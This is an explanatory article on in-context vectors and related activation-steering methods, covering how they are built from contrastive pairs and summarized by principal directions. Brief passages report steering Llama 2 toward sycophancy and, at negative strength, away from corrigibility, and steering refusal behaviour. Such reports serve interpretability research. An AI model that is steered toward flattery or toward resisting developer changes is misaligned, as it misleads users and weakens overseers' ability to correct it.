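# In-Context Vectors Built from Contrastive Demonstration Pairs

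## Demonstrations, hidden states and steering

An in-context vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while the model writes, to change its style or get it to perform a task. They compute the list from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a toxic comment and a clean rewrite of it. Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou introduced the method in *In-Context Vectors*, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They offered it as an alternative to the usual practice of putting examples in the prompt to show a model what to do.

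### Learning from the prompt

Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, full →", a capable language model will very probably continue with "empty". Three examples, called demonstrations, are enough, even though the prompt never mentions opposites. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning. They studied it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The weights stayed fixed while the model read the demonstrations and answered. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, a one-shot prompt one, and a zero-shot prompt none. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

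Brown and colleagues' zero-shot prompts had no demonstrations but still included an instruction. Later work on vectors often drops the instruction too, so the model gets only "full →". Accuracy without a vector is then close to zero on many tasks, so large gains over that baseline are easier to achieve than they sound.

What a model takes from the demonstrations is less obvious. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether it learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) recount in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* that later experiments found some of both. Models often keep much of their accuracy when the answers in the demonstrations are falsified, which suggests recognition. But larger models can also follow input-label pairings that contradict their training. The prompt about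 opposites needs only recognition, since any decent model already knows that "empty" is the opposite of "full". Recognition would not help if the demonstrations paired each word with an arbitrary code.

Demonstrations also take up compute or memory, because the model has to process them with every new query or store the results of that processing. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) give this as the practical reason for replacing them with a vector in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. A researcher processes the demonstrations once, keeps a short list of numbers, and leaves the demonstrations out of later prompts.

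### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each of its hidden states has 12,288 numbers. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers.

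Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads work in parallel and move information from one token's hidden state to another's, which is how "cold" and "short" can affect what the model computes at the last arrow. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in total. The feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately.

Neither component overwrites what was there before. Each computes a result and adds it, so the arithmetic for one layer, in the form that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, use, is:

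new hidden state = old hidden state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The hidden state at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

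### Steering by addition

Layers pass information along by adding to a sum, so a researcher can steer a model by adding to that sum too. As the model generates each token, it computes hidden states layer by layer. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, and later layers take the altered sum as their input. The steering vector v is a list of numbers, prepared in advance, of the same length as h. The number α sets the strength, so a larger value pushes the hidden state further along v, and a negative value pushes it the opposite way. Steering leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged.

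In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) prompted Llama 2 7B for an opinion on eating only dessert at every meal. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) at layer 13 with strength 2, the model's reply described this as a great idea. With strength −2, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, fat and calories. Larger strengths made the writing worse, so the researchers used a limited range.

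Their measurements are more mixed than the example. On 50 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, here meaning willingness to accept changes developers want to make, the larger Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the figure from 0.63 to 0.60. So a vector that produces a striking reply in one setting may do very little in another.

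Todd and colleagues first checked whether a direction in the hidden states of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, can represent a recognizable task. They averaged the last token's hidden states at layer 12 over few-shot antonym prompts, then added the average while the model processed a new word without any demonstrations. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time, so the hidden states evidently hold some information about the task. But a plain average captures it poorly. Over six tasks, adding the average at layer 9 raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations in the prompt, so the low score reflects the vector rather than a lack of ability in the model.

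### The in-context vector and its relatives

A researcher builds an in-context vector from contrastive pairs of texts, one without the wanted property and one with it. The model processes each text separately, and the researcher records the last token's hidden state at each layer. Subtracting the unwanted text's hidden state from the wanted one's gives a difference vector for each pair, and a single principal direction summarizes these differences across all pairs. While the model writes, the researcher multiplies this direction by a strength and adds it to every token's hidden state at every layer. *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates the method in these terms. All four of the method's inventors co-wrote that paper.

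Three similar methods date from the same few months of 2023, and it is easy to mix them up.

A **task vector** is a hidden state copied from a few-shot prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by a dummy query. They took the hidden state at the final arrow from one intermediate layer, then replaced the hidden state at the same point in a prompt with a new query and no demonstrations. Building a task vector involves no subtraction, and the vector replaces a hidden state, whereas an in-context vector is added to one.

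A **function vector** is a sum of attention heads' outputs. Todd and colleagues chose the heads by shuffling the answers in few-shot prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average over intact prompts, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then added the average outputs of the most effective heads (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and inserted the sum at a single layer.

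**Contrastive activation addition**, used in the dessert example, is the method most similar to in-context vectors. It also subtracts hidden states within contrastive pairs, but it takes the mean of the difference vectors and usually adds it at one layer. Panickssery and colleagues built each pair from one multiple-choice question, ending the two texts with different answer letters.

The last method grew out of an even simpler one in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which makes a vector from just one pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs so that accidental differences between any two texts would largely average out. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still defines the vector as the mean difference at one layer and adds it back at that layer.

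Both methods that start from few-shot prompts improve accuracy substantially. Over 18 simple tasks, including translation and naming capitals, Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the bare query reached 10 to 20%. Function vectors reached 57.5% on the six tasks where the plain average had reached 9.5%. Most of these tasks need a one-word answer, and Hendel and colleagues restricted theirs to a single token, so neither result is much evidence about longer writing.

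In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) compared task vectors, which replace a hidden state, with function vectors, which are added to it. On tasks about negated sentences, task vectors tended to do better at later layers. One explanation they propose is that replacement erases what the model has already computed, while addition keeps it in the sum. They did not test this explanation separately, and the two kinds of vector are also built differently. If this explanation is right, it also applies to in-context vectors, which are only added.

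Papers use these names inconsistently. "Task vector" first meant a difference between the weights of two models, and Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the term. Horiba and colleagues now use it for the average difference between hidden states with and without information about the task. This is closer to contrastive activation addition than to the copied hidden state that Hendel and colleagues use.

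### Top-down and bottom-up

In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), Brumley, Kwon and colleagues call function vectors a bottom-up method and in-context vectors a top-down one. Bottom-up work starts with small parts of the network, such as individual neurons or attention heads, and establishes what each contributes. Top-down work starts with a concept, such as honesty or politeness, and looks for a corresponding pattern across the whole hidden state, without asking which parts produce it. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues took this contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between neurons and another by the activity of whole populations of them. They argued that the second approach had shown more promise for complex phenomena and that AI research lacked a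 counterpart to it.

The labels fit the two methods that Brumley and colleagues compared better than they fit some others. Contrastive activation addition is fairly clearly top-down. Brumley and colleagues group task vectors with function vectors, saying that both involve a closer analysis of the parts that cause the behavior. But for task vectors, Hendel and colleagues copied an entire hidden state and searched only for the best layer, without singling out any attention heads.

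The labels also describe only how a researcher finds the vector. Brumley and colleagues followed the original methods for applying each type, and added function vectors at one layer, about a third of the way up the model, and in-context vectors at every layer. If one type does better on some task, the reason might be how the vector was found or where it was added.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

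While the demonstrations are in the prompt, attention heads can attend to them again at each new token, and the information they retrieve can depend on the query. A fixed vector built from those demonstrations adds the same numbers for every query.

Using a fixed vector may be no great loss for a behavioral task, which asks for a broad shift in manner or content. The vector that makes one comment less toxic could plausibly work on the next. A mapping task, such as naming a country's capital, has one right output for each input, so a fixed vector cannot contain the answers. It could still work by triggering an ability the model already has. Todd and colleagues interpret function vectors this way, and they have some evidence for it. The effect drops sharply when they add the vector in the late layers, as one would expect if the layers after that point compute the answer.

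*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted task vector acts like a single representative demonstration. If so, a model given the vector should perform about as well as it would with a one-shot prompt, however many demonstrations were used to build the vector.

Kwon and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with one computed for each query. Their method uses linear regression to predict, from the query's hidden state, how the demonstrations would have shifted that state. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, its average accuracy was 9.2% better than that of earlier task-vector methods. This suggests that a fixed vector loses something that depends on the query, but the new method also differs from the older ones in other ways, which may account for part of the gain.

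Published tests of in-context vectors on mapping tasks disagree. Brumley and colleagues found that they performed much worse than function vectors, while *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that they performed better on most tasks when the prompt had no demonstrations.

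## What a contrastive pair contrasts

Ideally, the two texts in a contrastive pair differ only in the wanted property. If x is the text without it, y is the text with it, and h(x) and h(y) are their last tokens' hidden states at one layer, the pair's difference vector there is

d = h(y) − h(x)

Each hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so one pair gives 131,072 numbers across the model's 32 layers. Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes what they have in common and keeps every difference, including those the researcher never meant to contrast.

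### Why the last token

Two texts rarely have the same number of tokens, so the researcher needs one hidden state per text. The last token's hidden state is the natural choice because attention heads in these models move information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Gotta see both sides of the story.", the hidden state for the final period can depend on every word, but the hidden state for "see" cannot depend on "story". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives this as the reason a model can predict the next word from the last hidden state alone.

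The last hidden state can reflect the whole text but may still reflect its style poorly. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors for switching languages worked better when built from an average over all tokens, and suggested that the last token depends too much on its position and on closing punctuation. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model toward more complex explanations. A language model rated the difficulty of the results at 4.26 out of 10 when the vector came from the last token and 8.42 when it came from averaged tokens. Switching from the last token to the average also raised the score for contrastive activation addition from 5.37 to 8.00.

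Even the choice among single tokens matters. In tests on 512 concepts, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) steered 49.3% of them when it always used the same formatting marker in the prompt, and 78.2% when it used attention to choose the token. However, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for recognizing a concept in a text, directions built from averaged hidden states never did better than those built from the last token. None of these experiments tested in-context vectors, but they suggest the last token is more a convenient choice than an obviously good one.

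### A formality pair worked through

Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, collected about 110,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers and paid people to rewrite them formally. One of their pairs is "Gotta see both sides of the story." and "You have to consider both sides of the story."

Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden state had only four numbers, and that the final period had these at some layer:

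- informal: (0.9, −0.3, 1.2, 0.4)
- formal: (1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.1)
- difference vector: (0.1, 1.1, 0.0, −0.3)

The third number is the same for both sentences, so it cancels out. The other three differ, but they don't show which difference between the sentences is responsible. The change from "gotta" to "have to" is the kind the researcher wants. The formal sentence also has a subject and is two words longer, so its final period comes later. "Consider" is more formal than "see", but its meaning is also slightly different. Topic and final punctuation are the same in both sentences, so they should contribute little.

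Many pairs differ in more than formality. "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" became "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program." The rewrite drops the capitals and exclamation marks, sounds less enthusiastic, and specifies that "it" is a program. Rao and Tetreault examined 50 rewrites and found paraphrased wording in 47%, changed capitalization in 46% and changed punctuation in 40%. Average length barely changed, from 11.93 words to 12.56. The rewrites did not fully preserve meaning. For sentences about family and relationships, raters gave even expert workers' rewrites an average of 4.56 out of 6 for preserving it.

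Some of these changes, such as added capital letters, are arguably part of formality, so whether they contaminate the vector depends on what the researcher means by "formal".

A small mismatch can have a large effect if it falls on the last token. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, and translated the difference vectors back into words. When both sentences ended in "dull", the results included "literary" and "seminar". When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference vector at the first layer had a length of 30 instead of 3 to 5, and it translated mostly into word endings such as "ers" and "ly". Words related to the novel and the lecture appeared only in the last few layers. The "story" pair avoids this problem because both sentences end in a period, but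 the "AWESOME" pair does not. In-context vectors may be especially sensitive to such mismatches because they use the difference at every layer, including the early ones where the mismatch dominates.

### Three ways to build a pair

The formality example is a rewrite pair. Researchers have also built in-context vectors from pairs that repeat the same question on both sides.

| Kind of pair | Text without the property | Text with the property | What else differs |
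|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Source text | Rewritten text | Wording, length, punctuation, sometimes meaning |
| Question and answer | Question with a random answer | Same question with the correct answer | The words and length of the answer |
| Instruction | Question after one instruction | Same question after the opposite instruction | The wording of the instructions |

A rewrite pair isolates whatever the rewriting changed. This suits behavioral tasks, where the goal is to produce that change, better than mapping tasks. If the two texts are "France" and "Paris", the model processes them separately, so the country and its capital never appear in the same text. The difference between their representations may reflect how city names differ from country names, but it is hard to see how it could represent the rule that connects a country to its capital.

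Brumley and colleagues built pairs of question-and-answer texts for their mapping tasks. Both texts in a pair have the same layout and the same input after the letter Q, but after the letter A, one has the correct output and the other has a random string of one to five words. The pair therefore isolates the difference between a fitting answer and an unfitting one. Part of that difference may have little to do with the particular task, because a correct synonym and a correct capital city are both more closely related to the question than a random string is.

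Liu and colleagues used instruction pairs for mathematics. In each pair, one text puts "Solve the mathematics problem with step-by-step detailed reasoning" before a problem, and the other puts an instruction to answer directly before the same problem. Both texts end with the same words, so the last tokens match and the content of the problem largely cancels, leaving the effect of the instruction on how the model processes the problem. This only works for a property that the model can already produce on request. Because every pair contains the same two instructions, any accidental difference in their wording affects every difference vector.

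The multiple-choice pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used also contrast something incidental, the answer token. *TopoSteer* (2026) found that difference vectors from this kind of pair fall into two groups, depending on which answer token the researcher assigned to the wanted behavior. If the assignments are balanced, the groups' opposite effects cancel in a mean. They would not cancel in an uncentered principal direction, which depends on squared projections and so ignores signs.

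### The capitalization test

Brumley and colleagues began using question-and-answer pairs after rewrite pairs had failed on a very easy task, in which Llama 2 7B Chat had to capitalize the first letter of a word. They first tried five pairs in the original format, each made up of an uncapitalized word and its capitalized form. They expected an improvement because the original work on in-context vectors had reported success with capitalization.

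| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No vector | 28.8% |
| In-context vector, rewrite pairs | 25.9% |
| In-context vector, question-and-answer pairs | 66.5% |
| Function vector | 97.1% |

The vector built from rewrite pairs did no better than no vector. Changing the pairs raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points and barely affected fluency, but the function vector still performed far better.

This result is some evidence against the idea that a good pair is just a closely matched one. Two texts that differ only in the case of one letter are about as closely matched as texts can be, while a random answer and a correct one differ in many ways. One possible reason for the result is that the task requires the model to repeat a word in a new form, and only the question-and-answer pairs contain the word and its new form together. A simpler explanation is that the test prompts used the same Q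 and A layout, so these pairs resembled the test more closely. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

Brumley and colleagues lean toward the view that in-context vectors overfit to the style of the pairs, so they work well in settings that closely resemble the pairs but lose their effect elsewhere. Question-and-answer pairs don't always help. On behavioral tasks they could severely damage the model's fluency, so the researchers went back to using rewrite pairs for those tasks.

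### Different samples, different vectors

The choice of pairs matters even when the format stays the same. Brumley and colleagues built several vectors from different samples of one dataset, using the same number of pairs and applying each vector at the same strength. The effects differed greatly, and whether a vector steered the model at all depended heavily on its pairs. The differences were most visible when the task was to turn negative sentiment into positive.

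A simple model helps to explain this. Write the difference vector for pair i as

dᵢ = s + c + eᵢ

where s is the wanted property, c is any unwanted difference that recurs across the pairs, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i. If the peculiarities are unrelated to one another, averaging m pairs shrinks them by a factor of √m. With five pairs they still have about 45% of their original size, so two samples of five can easily give quite different vectors. With 500 pairs they are down to about 4%. The recurring difference c does not shrink at all.

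The results in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) fit this account. As the number of pairs grew, the average difference between the two sides shrank, yet steering improved. The paper recommends collecting more pairs instead of looking for the most extreme ones. Papers on steering seldom report how much a result depends on the sample. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this directly by building vectors from several subsets of the same size and seeing how much the improvement varies.

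### Content that leaks into the vector

Recurring differences are harder to deal with because more data of the same kind doesn't remove them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates free-form sentiment data with a person who is happy because it is sunny and one who is not happy because it is raining. If many pairs were like this, the vector would contain weather as well as mood. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age vector built from prompts that paired young women with old men changed the gender of people in images along with their age.

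Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a topic bias damages steering vectors by planting one in the examples. They built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples with about 90% on one topic. Each vector was the average hidden state for its concept minus the average over all the concepts. The skewed data lowered the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that goes up to 2. It also turned the vectors toward the planted topic. Their cosine similarity with the topic's direction reached 0.849, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

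The researchers knew the topic's direction, so they could subtract it, which brought the score back to 0.583. They also tested a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, and it scored 0.543. These vectors came from groups of texts rather than matched pairs, so the topics could not cancel within a pair. The experiment shows how much damage a recurring difference can do, but topic should be less of a problem with a set of good rewrite pairs.

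### Whether better pairs solve the problem

One approach is to generate many pairs automatically and discard the bad ones. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, did this for vectors that steer a model from one word to a related one. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they paired the clues "money, finance, bonds, reserve" with "money, finance, teller, account". The shared clues hold the subject constant, and the others supply the contrast. The team kept about a quarter of the 500 candidates for each pair of words, removing lists that revealed the answer, differed too much in length, nearly repeated one another, or could not be distinguished using the model's hidden states.

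They then applied the format to behavior. On prompts the model ought to refuse, a language model scored replies steered with the new vector 1.66 out of 2 for refusal, against 1.36 for a vector from multiple-choice pairs. On harmless prompts, the new vector scored 0.28 and the multiple-choice vector 0.58. So the new vector was stronger and more selective. But it was an average of three vectors, each from about 165 pairs, so the gain may not come from the pairs alone. The researchers call the behavioral results preliminary.

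*Causal-Steer* does not use paired texts. Wang and colleagues argue that imperfectly matched pairs cause "content pollution", in which differences in meaning enter a vector meant for style. They trained a small set of additional weights on formal text, ran the model on the same input with and without those weights, and took the difference between the two runs. The resulting vector raised formality to 8.61 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for contrastive activation addition with averaged tokens. The same method also produced their low score for the last token, 4.26, which poorly matched inputs cannot explain because the inputs were identical. The method requires training the extra weights first, and avoiding training is much of the appeal of in-context vectors.

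Some properties may be impossible to isolate in a pair of texts. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, asked a language model to paraphrase an author's text and change only one aspect of its style. GPT-4.1 then judged which aspect had changed most. It chose the intended aspect in 98.5% of rewrites for vocabulary and 93.5% for tone, but in only 50.5% for figurative language and 25.5% for structure. A writer can swap a word without changing the rest of the sentence, but reorganizing an argument tends to change its syntax, tone and wording too.

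The cleanest pairs did not give the most effective vectors. On a measure of how closely the output matched the author's style, the vocabulary vector scored 0.310, the structure vector 0.399 and the figurative-language vector 0.463. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate a whole style, since the extra changes in a messy pair may also belong to that style. Those changes would be a defect if the aim were to change only formality.

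Generated pairs can also contain a recurring difference that is easy to miss. Tran and colleagues found that their vectors for different aspects had a large component in common. They interpret it mainly as the author's general style but concede that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases. In the detoxification data that Brumley and colleagues used, GPT-4 rewrote each toxic sentence, with permission to change the message where necessary, so only the clean side of each pair is GPT-4's prose. A vector built from those pairs could make a model sound more like GPT-4 as well as less toxic. Their sentiment pairs are less prone to this problem because GPT-4 wrote both reviews in each pair.

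## Summarizing the differences by a principal direction

The difference vector varies from one contrastive pair to the next, so a researcher who wants to steer with a single vector has to summarize them. An in-context vector uses a principal direction of the differences rather than their mean, which would be the obvious summary. Researchers disagree about whether the principal direction is a good choice.

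### The objective

The calculation uses the projection of each difference vector d onto a unit vector u (one of length 1). This projection is the dot product u · d, the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far d extends along u. If u is (1, 0) and d is (3, 1), the projection is 3. The projection is negative if d extends in the opposite direction to u.

Liu and colleagues join a text's last-token hidden states from all layers into one long list, so each pair has one long difference vector dᵢ. With m pairs, the in-context vector is the unit vector u that maximizes the average squared projection:

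(1/m) Σ (u · dᵢ)²

The vector is meant to lie closer to the hidden states of texts with the wanted property and further from those of texts without it. The formula doesn't guarantee this. It squares every projection, so a difference vector that points backwards along u counts as much as one that points forwards.

### Why the solution is an eigenvector

Each squared projection equals uᵀdᵢdᵢᵀu. Here dᵢdᵢᵀ is the outer product of dᵢ with itself, a square table (a matrix) whose entry in row j and column k is the jth number of dᵢ times the kth. The average of these tables over all pairs is the second-moment matrix:

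M = (1/m) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The objective is then uᵀMu. An eigenvector of M is a vector q that M stretches without turning, so that Mq = λq, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. Since M is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Any unit vector u is a combination a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + … whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and for that combination

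uᵀMu = λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ₁. It reaches λ₁ when u = q₁. The in-context vector is therefore the top eigenvector of M.

For Llama 2 7B, M would have about 17 billion entries, but nobody needs to build it. Writing out the equation Mu = λ₁u gives

u = (1/(mλ₁)) Σ (u · dᵢ) dᵢ

So the vector is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, and each pair's weight is proportional to the projection of its difference vector on u. Software can compute the weights using only the dot products between the difference vectors, which form a table of 25 numbers for five pairs.

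Because of the weights, a principal direction can differ from the mean, which gives every pair the same weight. For example, the difference vectors (4, 2) and (2, 0) have a mean of (3, 1), which points 18.4° above the horizontal. Their principal direction points 22.5° above it, closer to the longer vector's 26.6°. A badly matched pair with an unusually long difference vector can therefore pull the principal direction toward itself more than it pulls the mean.

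### Measuring from zero or from the mean

The standard statistical technique for finding principal directions is principal component analysis, or PCA. It normally subtracts the mean from the data first and then finds the direction of greatest variance. Liu and colleagues' formula does not subtract anything, so it measures from zero. If μ is the mean difference and C is the covariance matrix, (1/m) Σ (dᵢ − μ)(dᵢ − μ)ᵀ, then

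M = C + μμᵀ

For any unit vector u, this means that

average squared projection = variance of the projections + (u · μ)²

An uncentered analysis maximizes the whole right-hand side, while a centered one maximizes only the variance. Centering therefore discards the mean difference, which is usually what the researcher built the pairs to find.

Two small sets of difference vectors show how much this can matter.

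| Set | Difference vectors | Mean | Uncentered direction | Centered direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2), (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In set A, the first number is always 3, so its average square is 9. The squares of the second numbers average 2.5, and the products of the two numbers (3, −3, 6 and −6) average zero. M therefore has 9 and 2.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the same direction as the mean. Centering makes the first number 0 in every vector, so only the second number still varies and the centered direction is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the component that all four pairs share.

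Set B shows that an uncentered analysis can also fail to find the direction of the mean. The average squares of the two coordinates are 1 and 9, so the top eigenvector is (0, 1) with or without centering, although the mean points along (1, 0).

*Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper that uses the same mathematics for investment signals, gives the general condition for the principal direction to match the mean direction. The mean direction has to be an eigenvector of M, and the average squared projection onto it has to be larger than onto any perpendicular direction. The mean direction is an eigenvector in both sets, but it is the top eigenvector only in set A. With (4, 2) and (2, 0), the mean direction is not an eigenvector, so the principal direction came close to it but did not match it.

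Real difference vectors may often resemble set A. Suppose each one is again s + c + eᵢ, the sum of the wanted property, a recurring unwanted difference and the pair's own peculiarities. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated peculiarities could be close to perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular to one another and to s + c, and equally long, every pair gets the same weight and the uncentered principal direction is the direction of the mean difference. Both summaries then contain c, so switching from one to the other does not remove it. The two directions differ when the pairs share a difference that varies in size or sign, as the second number does in set B.

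### Which way the vector points

If u maximizes the objective, so does −u, because squaring removes the sign. An eigenvector routine may return either one. With the wrong sign, a detoxification vector would make the text more toxic at positive strengths.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) fix the sign in their steering toolkit, EasySteer, by projecting hidden states onto the vector. They average the projections separately for texts with and without the property, and flip the vector if the texts with the property have the lower average. For matched pairs, the gap between the averages equals u · μ, so the check makes the vector agree with the mean difference. In set A the gap is 3, so the right sign is clear. In set B it is zero, so the check gives no reason to prefer either sign. A gap close to zero suggests that the principal direction does not capture the average difference.

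Zou and colleagues chose the sign by testing it on labeled examples. In one truthfulness experiment, they used 25 validation questions to pick the sign and the best layer. This bases the sign on something the researcher cares about, but it requires labeled data beyond what the method needs to find the direction.

Because the objective ignores signs, a researcher can also flip some of them to counteract the effect of centering. Zou and colleagues multiplied every second difference vector by −1 before applying PCA when looking for what they call functions, such as honesty or following instructions. This changes no squared projection, but it mostly cancels the mean. Set A becomes (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 2), (−3, 2), with a mean of (0, 1.5). A standard PCA routine subtracts that mean, which leaves the first numbers unchanged. The variance is 9 in the first number and 0.25 in the second, so the routine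 returns (1, 0), the same direction as PCA without centering.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that gives the difference vectors random signs. This works well on average but is risky with very few pairs. With five pairs, the signs have a 1 in 16 chance of all coming out the same, in which case centering removes the whole mean. Adding a negated copy of every difference vector is safer, because the mean of the doubled set is exactly zero and centering has no effect.

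### What a few pairs can reach

An in-context vector is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all such sums. Five pairs span at most five of the 131,072 dimensions in Llama 2 7B's joined hidden states. If part of the wanted property lies outside those five dimensions, the vector cannot contain it. The same is true of the mean difference, so no method of summarizing can make up for what the pairs lack.

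Centering further reduces the number of possible directions, because m vectors measured from their own mean span at most m − 1 dimensions. With two pairs, the only direction left is that of d₁ − d₂, and the subtraction cancels everything the pairs have in common. With a single pair, an uncentered analysis returns that pair's difference vector scaled to length 1, while centering reduces the vector to zero and leaves no direction to find.

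These numbers are realistic. Brumley and colleagues used five pairs in their capitalization test, and Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough for their version of PCA.

### All layers together or one at a time

Liu and colleagues' objective treats all layers together, whereas most steering software handles each layer separately. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), for example, defines one principal direction per layer.

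The joint calculation gives each pair one weight, based on its projection across all layers, and applies that weight to the pair's difference at every layer. One choice of sign also covers the whole vector. With separate calculations, a pair can have a large weight at one layer and a small one at another, and every layer needs its own sign. A wrong sign at one layer would make the vector there counteract the vectors at the other layers.

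A joint vector also has a total length of 1 across all its layers. Panickssery and colleagues note that hidden states generally grow exponentially in length with depth. If the differences grow as well, later layers will make up most of the joint vector. Suppose the difference for every pair has length 1 at an early layer and 10 at a late one. The joint vector then has a length of about 0.1 at the early layer and 0.995 at the late one, while calculating each layer separately gives a length of 1 at both. The joint version arguably has better proportions, since a shift of fixed size disturbs a short hidden state more than a long one.

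This makes strengths hard to compare between papers. A joint unit vector spread evenly over 32 layers has a length of 0.18 at each layer. At the same strength, unit vectors computed separately for each layer would produce a shift more than five times as large at each one.

The joint calculation can also lose a clear signal. Suppose the two numbers in set B come from an early and a late layer. Both pairs differ by 1 at the early layer, but at the late layer one differs by 3 and the other by −3. The joint direction is (0, 1), so it adds nothing at the early layer, the only layer where the pairs agree. Separate calculations would keep the early layer's contribution, but would also add an arbitrary push at the late layer.

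### Im and Li's theorem

The most direct criticism of principal directions comes from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They start from the idea that adding a steering vector v to the hidden state of a text without the property should give the hidden state of its partner. For pair i, the remaining error is dᵢ − v. They look for the v that makes the average squared length of this error as small as possible:

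L(v) = (1/m) Σ ‖dᵢ − v‖²

Their theorem is that the best v is the mean difference, μ. To prove it, they take the derivative of L with respect to v, which is 2(v − μ). It is zero only when v = μ, and since L is convex (shaped like a bowl), that point is the minimum. Expanding the squares also gives the cost of using any other vector:

L(v) = L(μ) + ‖v − μ‖²

In set B, the average squared error is 10 without steering and 9 with the mean difference. Adding the principal direction (0, 1) at strength α gives an error of 10 + α², so every nonzero strength is worse than no steering. In set A, the uncentered direction at strength 3 equals the mean difference and cuts the error from 11.5 to 2.5, while the centered direction only increases the error.

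The uncentered principal direction minimizes the total squared error when each pair can have its own strength cᵢ, which may be negative, along a shared unit vector u. The best strength for pair i is u · dᵢ, which leaves an error of ‖dᵢ‖² − (u · dᵢ)². Minimizing the total error therefore means maximizing the sum of squared projections, which is Liu and colleagues' objective. But researchers who steer a model normally use one strength for every text, and in that case, by the theorem, the mean is the better choice.

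### The seven-behavior test

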